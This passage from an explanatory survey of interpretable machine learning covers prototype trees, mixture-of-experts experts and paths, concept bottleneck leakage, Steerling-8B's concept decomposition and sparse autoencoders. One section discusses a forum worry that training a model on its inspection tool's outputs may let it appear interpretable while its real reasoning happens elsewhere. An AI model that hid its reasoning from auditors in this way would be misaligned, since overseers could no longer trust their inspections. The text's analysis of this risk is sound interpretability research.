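A perfect match has a similarity of 1, and a distance of 0.69 gives 0.5. During training, each image goes down both branches, weighted by similarity, as in the soft trees of the previous section. This lets the program adjust the network and the prototypes together. Afterwards it removes branches that don't favour any class and replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image, so that people can look at it. It can then send each new image down a single path by always taking the more likely branch, which gives the same answer as the soft tree for 98.7%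 of the bird photographs.

| Model | Birds (200 species) | Cars (196 types) |
|---|---|---|
| One ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% |
| Three ProtoTrees | 86.6% | 90.3% |
| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Uninterpretable networks | 85.8–87.5% | 93.6–93.8% |

A single tree for bird images has about 200 prototypes and tests eight of them for a typical image. Five trees test up to 45, and the reader has to combine five results. As with forests, combining trees improves accuracy but makes the explanation longer.

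The patches can show that a model relies on a misleading feature. One node distinguishes gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water behind them. Someone who sees the patch at that node knows that the model may fail on a tern in a garden.

It is harder to know what the model counts as similar. A patch may show a red chest, but the match could depend on its colour, its texture or the background. Nauta and colleagues noticed that people could not always see why the model judged an image similar to a prototype. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants. They measured a gap between people's judgements of similarity and those of the prototype models tested, including ProtoTree. A full tree with 511 nodes had overwhelmed people in pilot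 tests, so participants made only the last two decisions on each path. Across the study, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this design because people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and because participants did not see the model's similarity scores. However, a smaller study with a different task also found problems. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people tried to guess a class from its prototypes. They succeeded 55% of the time for ProtoTree and 98% for ProtoPNet, a prototype network without a tree. The task puts ProtoTree at a disadvantage because its prototypes separate groups of classes and need not be typical of any one class.

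Showing users more examples of each prototype may help. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), ProtoPNet users were right 51.5% of the time with one patch per prototype, which is no better than guessing, and 62.1% of the time with several.

### Learning the tree and its features together

Adaptive neural trees put small networks throughout the tree. As Nauta and colleagues describe them, each node can transform its input as well as choose a branch, and training grows the tree greedily instead of fixing its shape in advance. Wan and colleagues list one such tree at 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 97.6% for a neural-backed tree built on a large network. A reader can see the tree's shape but still has to understand the network at each node.

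*Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* (Good, Kovach and colleagues, 2023) uses simpler features instead, such as weighted sums of a few inputs. The method grows a tree, adjusts the weights to suit it, then discards the tree and grows a new one from the improved features. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. On a data set of wines, trees averaging two splits were 98.3% accurate, compared with 90.4% for ordinary trees averaging 8.5 splits and 97.7% for random forests with about 940 splits. But on sonar readings, the method reached about 80% accuracy, while the best ensemble reached 88%.

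A tree with nine splits classified MNIST's handwritten digits with 92.2% accuracy, and one with 162 splits reached 96.1%. People can view each split's weights as an image and check which pen strokes it responds to. Good and colleagues leave harder images to future work, so their trees remove the need for an opaque network only when the data are simple enough.

### Auditing a large model in pieces

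*Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a post on the forum LessWrong by machine learning engineer Nathan Helm-Burger, suggests applying the idea to an entire language model. Developers would divide the model into modules, each small enough for an expert to audit, and connect them in a tree or a similar structure whose branches can merge but never loop back. If an audit found a harmful module, developers could remove it or retrain only that branch.

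Helm-Burger imagines a future model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training sets. Researchers had understood about 5 × 10⁴ parameters of an image network well enough to rebuild them by hand, and the post assumes that a few years of progress will raise this to 5 × 10⁵. The model would then have

(3 × 10¹⁴) / (5 × 10⁵) = 6 × 10⁸ modules

which is far too many to examine. The post therefore aims for 5 × 10⁵ modules of 5 × 10⁵ parameters each, so the model has to shrink about a thousandfold. If an expert needed a week for each module, the audit would still take about 10,000 years of work.

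The most doubtful assumption is that the model can become so much smaller without losing much performance. Helm-Burger's hope depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that fairly simple concepts, which people could also use, are enough to describe the world well. The modules must also exchange so little information that experts can understand each one separately. Half a million modules form about 125 billion pairs, and if many of these interact in complicated ways, auditors will learn little about the whole model from its modules. Companies must also accept a slightly worse model so that they can inspect it.

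Helm-Burger proposes testing an expert's understanding by replacing a module with a hand-built version, training the network further and checking whether performance recovers. This test seems too lenient, because the other modules could learn to compensate for a wrong replacement. A stricter test would skip the extra training.

The planned first experiment was to copy the layers of GPT-2 small into a tree with random splits, train the splits, and label each branch with the words that occur unusually often there. In the post, Helm-Burger reports only preparatory work, adapting the code for adaptive neural trees and trying it on simple tabular data. The closest large-scale tests since then use models that their developers divided into parts to save computing power.

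### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The router computes a weighted sum of the token's activations for each expert and selects the experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where x is the token's activations, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not select. A model can thus have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that all of the top ten models with published architectures on one leaderboard used this design.

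A token's route through the experts resembles a path through a tree, but the branches merge after every layer because the selected experts all add their outputs to the same set of activations. The experts are also large. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and each expert has nearly 5 million parameters, about ten times as many as each of Helm-Burger's modules.

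Researchers had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular kinds of words. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude that experts mostly perform narrower tasks. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, another completes the names of chemicals after endings such as "-amine", and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

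To find these jobs, Herbst and colleagues collected the 20 passages in which each expert changed the model's activations most and had a language model describe those passages in one sentence. A second language model then used the description to distinguish passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. For most of the hundreds of experts, the F1 score was above 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

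The researchers also wrote new test sentences from the descriptions of 30 experts. In most cases, the described expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected next word. In 80% of the sentences meant for other experts, the router did not select it at all.

This work is encouraging, and it is the closest so far to auditing a large model module by module. But describing an expert in a sentence is much easier than understanding it well enough to rebuild it. The passages where an expert has the strongest effects may also not reveal its weaker functions. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative and checking them by switching experts off.

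Ye and colleagues argue that single experts respond to unrelated things, and that the interpretable unit is a token's path through the experts in several layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes different paths depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that share a path through nine middle layers often share a meaning across languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

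The two findings may be compatible, since an expert could have one main job and still process many other tokens. But paths are much less convenient to audit than experts. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers have 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, even counting only the top expert in each layer.

### Designs meant to make experts readable

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, try to make experts so small that each one handles a single topic. Their model has 262,144 experts per layer. Storing them separately would take too much memory, so the model builds each expert from two parts, with 512 choices for each part (512 × 512 = 262,144). The better of their two versions, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of similar size. The researchers could also suppress the model's knowledge of a subject or a language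 by switching off the relevant experts.

Experts sometimes respond to text outside their labeled topic. The expert that Park and colleagues label "chemical compounds" responds to HClO and SO₂, but also to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2" in a text about the benefits of two products.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, instead aim for fewer active units within each expert. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU units, which often output zero, and its router favours experts predicted to have few active units. In one comparison, switching to ReLU cut the average number of active units from about 4,091 to 166.

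Yang and colleagues trained several designs on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. Coverage measures how well the best single unit identifies each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the board. Higher scores are better for both.

| Design | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, similar to GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
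| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Monet (two versions) | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet was designed to be more readable, but it scores below the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because they share parts. These are small chess models, so the result may not carry over to language, but it shows that having many tiny experts does not guarantee readable ones. The standard mixture, which was not designed to be readable, achieves nearly all of MoE-X's gain in coverage. Herbst and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Single units matched single concepts better in mixtures of experts than in ordinary networks, especially when the router selected a smaller share of the experts.

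### What decides each turn

In every design that uses a deep network, people can see which path an input takes but not why the network sends it that way. A neural-backed tree may assign "animal" a probability of 90%, but it computes that number from unlabeled activations. ProtoTree's similarity score depends on 256 such activations, and a router's choice depends on thousands.

To study what routers respond to, Ye and colleagues used the fact that a router only computes weighted sums. This let them split a token's activations exactly into a part that affects the choice of experts at that layer and a part that cannot. The first part predicts the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35%. The second part predicts the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time, so the experts in one layer help produce the signal that selects experts in the next.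 To explain a routing choice, an auditor has to understand the earlier computation, which the list of experts does not describe.

When the data is a table with named columns, the router can be simple enough for a person to read. *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) therefore uses a linear model instead of a neural network to choose among small decision trees, so a person can check both the choice of tree and the path through it. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) adds other simple models to the trees but keeps the linear router.

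Pixels are not readable in this way, so trees for images need features that people can name. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (Chyung, Tsang and Liu, 2019) uses concepts such as "wheel" and "eyebrow", detected in a network's activations. The resulting tree agreed with the network on about 91% of images in a task with only four classes.

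## Making a network predict through named concepts

The concept tree at the end of the previous section used "wheel" and "eyebrow" only after researchers had detected them in a finished network. A concept bottleneck model has to predict such concepts itself and then base its decision on them:

input → concept scores → decision

Gao and colleagues credit Koh and colleagues with the first formal version, in 2020. Its first stage is a neural network with one output per concept. In the original design, the second stage adds up weighted concept scores, much as the bank's additive model added up contributions.

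Suppose a model distinguishes scarlet tanagers from northern cardinals using three concepts. For a photograph taken against the sun, it scores "red chest" at 0.9, "black wings" at 0.3 and "crest" at 0.4. The second stage then computes

tanager: 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9

cardinal: 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.1

and the model chooses "cardinal". A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are black can set that score to 1. The totals become 4.0 and 0.0, and the answer changes to "tanager".

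Training needs photographs with labels for the concepts as well as the species. It uses two losses, one for wrong concept scores and one for wrong decisions. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to combine them. In independent training, engineers train the stages separately, and the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, they train the first stage and then fit the second to its predicted scores. In joint training, they train both at once and minimise

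decision loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score is usually a probability, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have red chests, and no other concept separates them. If the first stage always scores "red chest" at 0.97 for one species and 0.91 for the other, it is right about the concept every time, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. It can compute 100 × (score − 0.94), which gives +3 for the first species and −3 for the second. A logistic function converts these values to a 95% and a 5% probability of the first species.

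Joint training rewards this change because, compared with scoring both species at 0.97, it raises the average concept loss by about 0.03 and lowers the decision loss by about 0.64 (both measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer). Sequential training doesn't reward it, but the first stage may happen to be more confident about one species, and the second stage can learn to use the difference. Independent training gives the second stage only zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use such differences.

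Leakage also spoils corrections. If a birdwatcher correctly confirms that a bird with a red-chest score of 0.91 has a red chest, the score rises to 1 and the total rises from −3 to +6, which changes the network's answer from right to wrong.

Accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognise men and stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper proposes a test that starts with the concepts whose true labels are least related to the decision. One simple classifier predicts the decision from those labels, and another predicts it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the scores contain information that the concept names don't cover.

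*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the leak between a concept and the decision as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the decision, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example of the two red-chested species, the true label contains no information about which one is in the picture, while the leaking score contains a full bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts, as when "red chest" reveals more about the wings than true chest colours would.

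*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines scores for both kinds of leakage and compares models that leak different amounts but do about equally well on ordinary tests. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two such scores, where zero means no leakage, for four designs that were each trained once.

| Design | Leakage about the decision | Leakage about other concepts |
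|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM (probabilistic) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM (energy-based) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design looks best on the leakage test only because it predicts the decision from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores leak little information, but they also explain little of the decision. A leakage test should therefore be paired with a check that the decision depends on the concepts.

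### Routes around the bottleneck

A strict bottleneck discards everything that isn't on the list of concepts. If two species differ only in the curve of the beak and beak shape isn't on the list, a model whose concept scores carry no other information can't separate them. Hybrid models add a side channel, a set of unlabelled activations that the second stage uses together with the concepts. This can restore the lost accuracy, but it can also leave most of a prediction unexplained. For example, a red chest might add 1.8 to a bird's score while the unlabelled activations add 5.

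Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM, a version for language models designed to reduce this problem. During training, an adversarial network learns to detect concept information in the side channel, and the model learns to remove what is detected. This keeps the side channel from duplicating the concepts, but the side channel can still dominate the decision.

Concept embedding models represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single score. The list can capture finer detail about the concept, but it can also carry information about other things. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined one such model on a standard collection of bird photographs. A classifier that used the model's hidden lists predicted the species 5.30 percentage points more accurately than one that used its visible concept scores. In a harder version of the task, the gap was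 16.34 points. Someone who reads only the scores therefore misses much of the information available to the stage that predicts the species.

The same paper's test for any model of this kind is to train a new classifier on the visible concept scores alone. If the original model is more accurate, it probably uses information from outside the scores.

### Concepts from questions to a language model

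Concept labels are expensive for people to write, but a language model can help. According to Madsen and colleagues, ChatGPT defined the concepts that CB-LLM uses to sort news stories and reviews. In a simpler design, a language model handles the whole first stage by answering a fixed list of yes/no questions about a text. A small tree, a linear model or a vote then turns the answers into a decision.

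A film review might read "the actors do their best with a lifeless script". The questions might be whether the reviewer praises the acting (+1), criticises the script (−2) or reports being bored (−2). The answers are yes, yes and no, so the total is −1 and the system classifies the review as negative. Anyone can check each answer against the review. A decision tree could reach the same result using only the questions on one path, which saves calls to the language model.

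Plain yes/no answers have no decimals that could carry extra information, and if nobody trains the language model on the final decision, training doesn't push it to encode any. Leakage is still possible, because the model's overall assessment of the review may influence every answer. A carelessly chosen question can also amount to the decision itself. "Would the reviewer recommend the film?" is an excellent first test for a tree, but it moves the entire judgement into the language model, where nobody can read it.

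Errors also accumulate. If the language model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four answers on a path right only 81% of the time. People can find these mistakes by reading the text, but they can't see why the language model made them.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

A language model chooses among about 100,000 possible tokens at every step, so it needs far more concepts than a bird classifier. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict through more than 100,000 concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model's release in February, and Madsen and colleagues' technical report followed in the summer. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens.

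For each token, the model's main stack of layers, the transformer, produces a list of 4,096 numbers called h. An ordinary language model turns h directly into logits, one for each token it could write. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training began, and u from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model formed without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Each concept has a score between 0 and 1 and its own list of 4,096 numbers, its vector. The model multiplies each vector by its score and adds the results to get k and u. Since a logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, it splits in the same way. With W as the weights for one token,

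logit = k·W + u·W + ε·W

Suppose h has only two numbers, (2.0, 1.2), and the token "deduction" has weights (1.0, 0.5). The known concept "tax law" has a score of 0.8 and the vector (2.0, 0.5). One unknown concept has a score of 0.5 and the vector (0.4, 2.0).

| Part | Numbers | Contribution to "deduction" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: "tax law" | (1.6, 0.4) | 1.8 |
| Unknown concept | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.7 |
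| Residual | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.1 |
| Total | (2.0, 1.2) | 2.6 |

In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one token, so a complete explanation includes up to 160 concepts plus the residual.

The split is always exact because the residual makes up any difference, so exactness alone is little evidence that the explanation is useful. Splitting any language model's final activations this way, even with randomly chosen vectors, would still give parts that add up to the right logit. The explanation is useful only if the concept vectors match their names and the residual is small, and training has to achieve both.

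### What training asks of the concepts

Training combines the usual loss for wrong tokens with three others. The concept loss compares concept scores with labels, which cover passages of roughly 150 tokens or more and don't mark the tokens that express a concept. The program therefore computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃) …

where the k's are the concept's scores for the hidden tokens in the passage. Scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.71. One high score is enough, so the model can learn for itself where the concept belongs.

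The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones leave out, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises overlap between the two groups, because if both contain the same information, the split between them becomes arbitrary, as it did for missed payments and debts, which always occurred together. The program also randomly drops the residual during training so that the model can't rely on it too much.

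To limit leakage, the program replaces the predicted scores in the sum with the true labels, always at first and half the time later. In a small-scale test, phasing out the true labels early in training didn't affect the model's performance, but the concept vectors matched their names much less well, rating about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. The full model switched to using only its own scores in a later stage of training and kept a rating of 3.77.

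### Where the names came from

Guide Labs needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, far too many for people to label by hand. Its labelling system, Atlas, started with 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million passages. A language model gave these passages about 500 million short tags, such as "missing pet". A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe subject matter, while about 80 describe tone, 38 record references to demographic groups and eight concern AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the labels.

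A smaller model then learned to assign the labels and applied them to 11 billion passages. Its labels were less accurate than the original tags. A language model rated how well the labels fitted the passages, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). They averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the tags. Many of Steerling-8B's training labels therefore describe minor aspects of a passage.

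Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For 100 concepts, nine participants saw the words that occur unusually often in passages with that label, but not the name itself. They wrote their own name and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%. Eight participants then rated several names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

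| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

So the language model was at least as good as people at naming a list of words. But the lists came from passages that Atlas had labelled, so the study tests the labels, not how Steerling-8B uses them. A concept could be well named "tax law" in the library and still respond to something else inside the model.

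Two other measurements come closer. For a sample of the known concepts, a language model rated how well the name matched the tokens whose logits the concept's vector raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, between "partially" and "mostly" matching. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, but most flags for a rare concept could still be wrong. If a concept occurs in one passage in 1,000, a detector with this AUC might find 90% of those passages and also flag 10% of the others, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

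### How much of a prediction the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure concept contribution as

(|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

where the bars mean that negative contributions count as positive. Averaged over new text, this was 0.876 for Steerling-8B before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, and 0.893 afterwards. The residual accounts for the rest.

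The 0.876 figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it could describe a model that predicts mainly through named concepts or one that hardly uses them. Madsen and colleagues don't report the share from known concepts alone. In the "deduction" example, the combined share is 2.5/2.6, or 96%, but "tax law" accounts for only 1.8/2.6, or 69%. People can study the unknown concepts and name them later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 of them, including some for British spelling and broken Unicode characters. These names are post-hoc explanations, so they may not fit.

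Taking absolute values can also understate the residual's role. If the known concepts contribute +10, the unknown concepts −9 and the residual +1, the concept contribution is 19/20, or 95%, even though the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2.

Removing the residual tests more directly than the 0.876 figure whether the concepts carry most of the information the model needs. When Guide Labs removed it from the finished model, performance changed only a little on several benchmarks, which suggests that they do. Neither result separates the contribution of the named concepts from that of the rest.

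### The cost in capability

To find out whether the concept layer makes models worse, Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes with and without it. They fitted curves to the lowest loss that each design could reach with a given amount of computing. From their curves, doubling the computing power lowers the loss by these amounts:

| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
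|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Diffusion | 3.6% | 4.9% |

As models grow, the loss falls slightly faster with concepts because the small models waste much of their capacity on the concept library. The library is the same size in every model, so it makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and about 4% in Steerling-8B. The faster fall is therefore not evidence that concepts help. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had reached the same conclusion from an earlier set of models.

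The evidence for this is good at small scale. The curves for models with concepts are based on training runs of between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as many as the largest of them. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 that the better of two fitted curves predicted. But Madsen and colleagues don't compare it with an otherwise identical model without the concept layer, so the estimate of how much the layer hurts performance at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

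They compare it instead with open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, whose developers used 2 to 16 times more computing power. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction training, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
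| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B scores about a tenth below the average of its peers, and the gap grows to about a quarter after instruction training. The concept layer may not account for much of this gap, since Steerling-8B was also trained with less computing power and its main training run included little mathematics or code. Still, a developer who chose it over its peers would give up a good deal of performance for the explanations.

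### What went wrong during training

The residual was a compromise that improved the model's predictions. In the design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025, the output layer received only the sum of the known and unknown concepts, so every prediction had to go through them. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, concept contribution is 100% by definition, but the loss was clearly worse from the start. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. They kept the residual and later made the model depend on it less by dropping it at a rate of 30% during training instead of 10%.

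The known and unknown concepts also became entangled. The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of the main training run and then rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that reached their hardest settings at about the same time. By then, training was hiding most of the input tokens and replacing fewer of the predicted concepts with correct ones. Small-scale tests had not shown the problem.

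Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens, hiding fewer tokens on average and adding a penalty for overlap between the residual and the known concepts. The independence loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546, but rose to 2.863 after instruction training. They are unsure why, and suggest that the concepts in an answer may differ more from those in the preceding text than they do in ordinary documents. The instruction-trained model, which is the version people would chat with, therefore has the highest concept contribution but also the most overlap between named and unnamed concepts.

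Steering was unreliable too. To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, a user adds the concept's vector to the activations in the later layers. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from late in the main training run. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

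| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, main training run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the model toward a concept produced more of that concept than prompting did, but the text was worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active however strongly the researchers steered. The model had never been steered during training, so they added four short training phases with steering. These used text with concept labels for individual tokens and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for writing words typical of it. The ratings for concept presence and text quality both improved, but the combined rating only matched what prompting had achieved on the earlier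 checkpoint.

Turning a concept down can make unrelated tokens more likely. A concept's vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it reverses both effects. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now lower only the logits that the concept would have raised. The birdwatcher's correction at the start of this section had no such side effects because each concept in that model had only two weights, one for each species, whereas each concept in Steerling-8B has a weight for each of about 100,000 tokens.

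### Whether the model only looks interpretable

A forum post from the online AI safety community, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to Guide Labs training the model to make its concept scores match labels. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tool used to inspect it. Such training may teach a model to produce the results the tool checks for while its real reasoning happens elsewhere. The post suggests that Steerling-8B may appear interpretable even though its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

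Taken literally, that goes too far, because the concept scores are part of the sum that produces each logit. If "tax law" drops from 0.8 to 0 and the residual stays the same, the logit for "deduction" falls by exactly 1.8. The steering results also show that the concept vectors affect what the model writes, and the test without the residual suggests that the model doesn't rely mostly on a hidden side channel.

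The worry is more convincing when applied to the transformer, which computes h, and therefore all the concept scores, in 32 layers as opaque as those of any other language model. The concept layer comes after the last of these, when the model's output is nearly determined. "Tax law" may be active because the transformer has already selected "deduction" through some unknown computation. The explanation then correctly lists what went into the final sum but gives little insight into why the model produced that word.

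Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and the model correctly writes 408. A named concept for multiplication might raise the logits of all numbers, but a list of topics has no entry that favours 408 over 418. The preference for 408 presumably comes from unknown concepts, the residual or small differences in the scores of named concepts. To find out whether the model calculated the answer or had memorised it, an auditor has to look inside the transformer.

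A concept's name may also leave out some of the information its score carries. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could contain hidden information about gender. An auditor could then change its score, see exactly the predicted effect on the output, and still not notice that the model treats men and women differently. Their four measures of interpretability wouldn't necessarily detect this. The concept loss compares scores with labels, as ordinary concept accuracy does, and the independence loss measures overlap between known and unknown concepts, not extra information inside a known one. Applying the leakage tests developed for image models would be a natural next step. An auditor could take passages with the same true label for "sports" and check whether the model's "sports" score still helps to predict the gender of the person described.

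Steerling-8B can also search the 11 billion passages in its training data for those that most resemble its output. Guide Labs advertises this as tracing output to training data, but Madsen and colleagues state in the technical report that it measures similarity, not influence. A passage near the top of the list may have had no effect on the answer, and the search can't identify which passages did.

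## Finding readable features inside large networks

Steerling-8B learned to use named concepts because its developers trained it with labels for them. Most language models are trained only to predict text and answer requests, so researchers who want to trace their decisions have to look for features in a finished network whose units have no names.

The weights in the bank's additive model come close to showing how important each feature is to a decision, because every contribution belongs to a feature such as income. Weights are harder to interpret in a large network, where each belongs to a unit and one unit may respond to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known unit in an early image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a reader could not tell from a large weight on it which of the two had mattered.

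### Three features in two numbers

The usual explanation for such units is superposition. If a network needs more features than it has dimensions, it can store them as overlapping directions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis as an ordinary network approximating a much larger one whose features would not be tangled.

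Suppose a layer has two units but has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. A later layer can read a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction:

| Active features | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
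|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is active, ReLU units replace the two negative readings with zero, and the output is exactly right. If A and B are active together, the network recovers both at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when no features are active.

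The arrangement works well when features are rare. If each of three features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active in half of inputs, the figure is 57%.

The example also shows why weights are a poor guide to importance. Suppose the network's output is twice the first unit's activation. Feature A then raises the output by 2, while B and C each lower it by 1, even though all three act through the same weight.

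Larger layers have room for many more features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If ten other features are active at full strength, a reading of one feature is typically off by about √10/64, or 0.05. With a thousand active, it would be off by about 0.5. So a network can store a huge number of features this way if it uses few of them at a time.

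### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, zᵢ is how active it is for this input, and b and c are constants. Training minimises

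‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and rewritten activations. The second penalizes each active feature, so that most of them stay at zero. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the program could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the z's smaller. After training, researchers name each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, much as others did for the experts in mixture-of-experts models.

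Several combinations of the dictionary's directions A, B and C reproduce the activations (0.5, 0.87) in the table. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 work, but so do 2, 2 and 1, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty selects the first combination, which is correct, because its strengths total 2 rather than 5.

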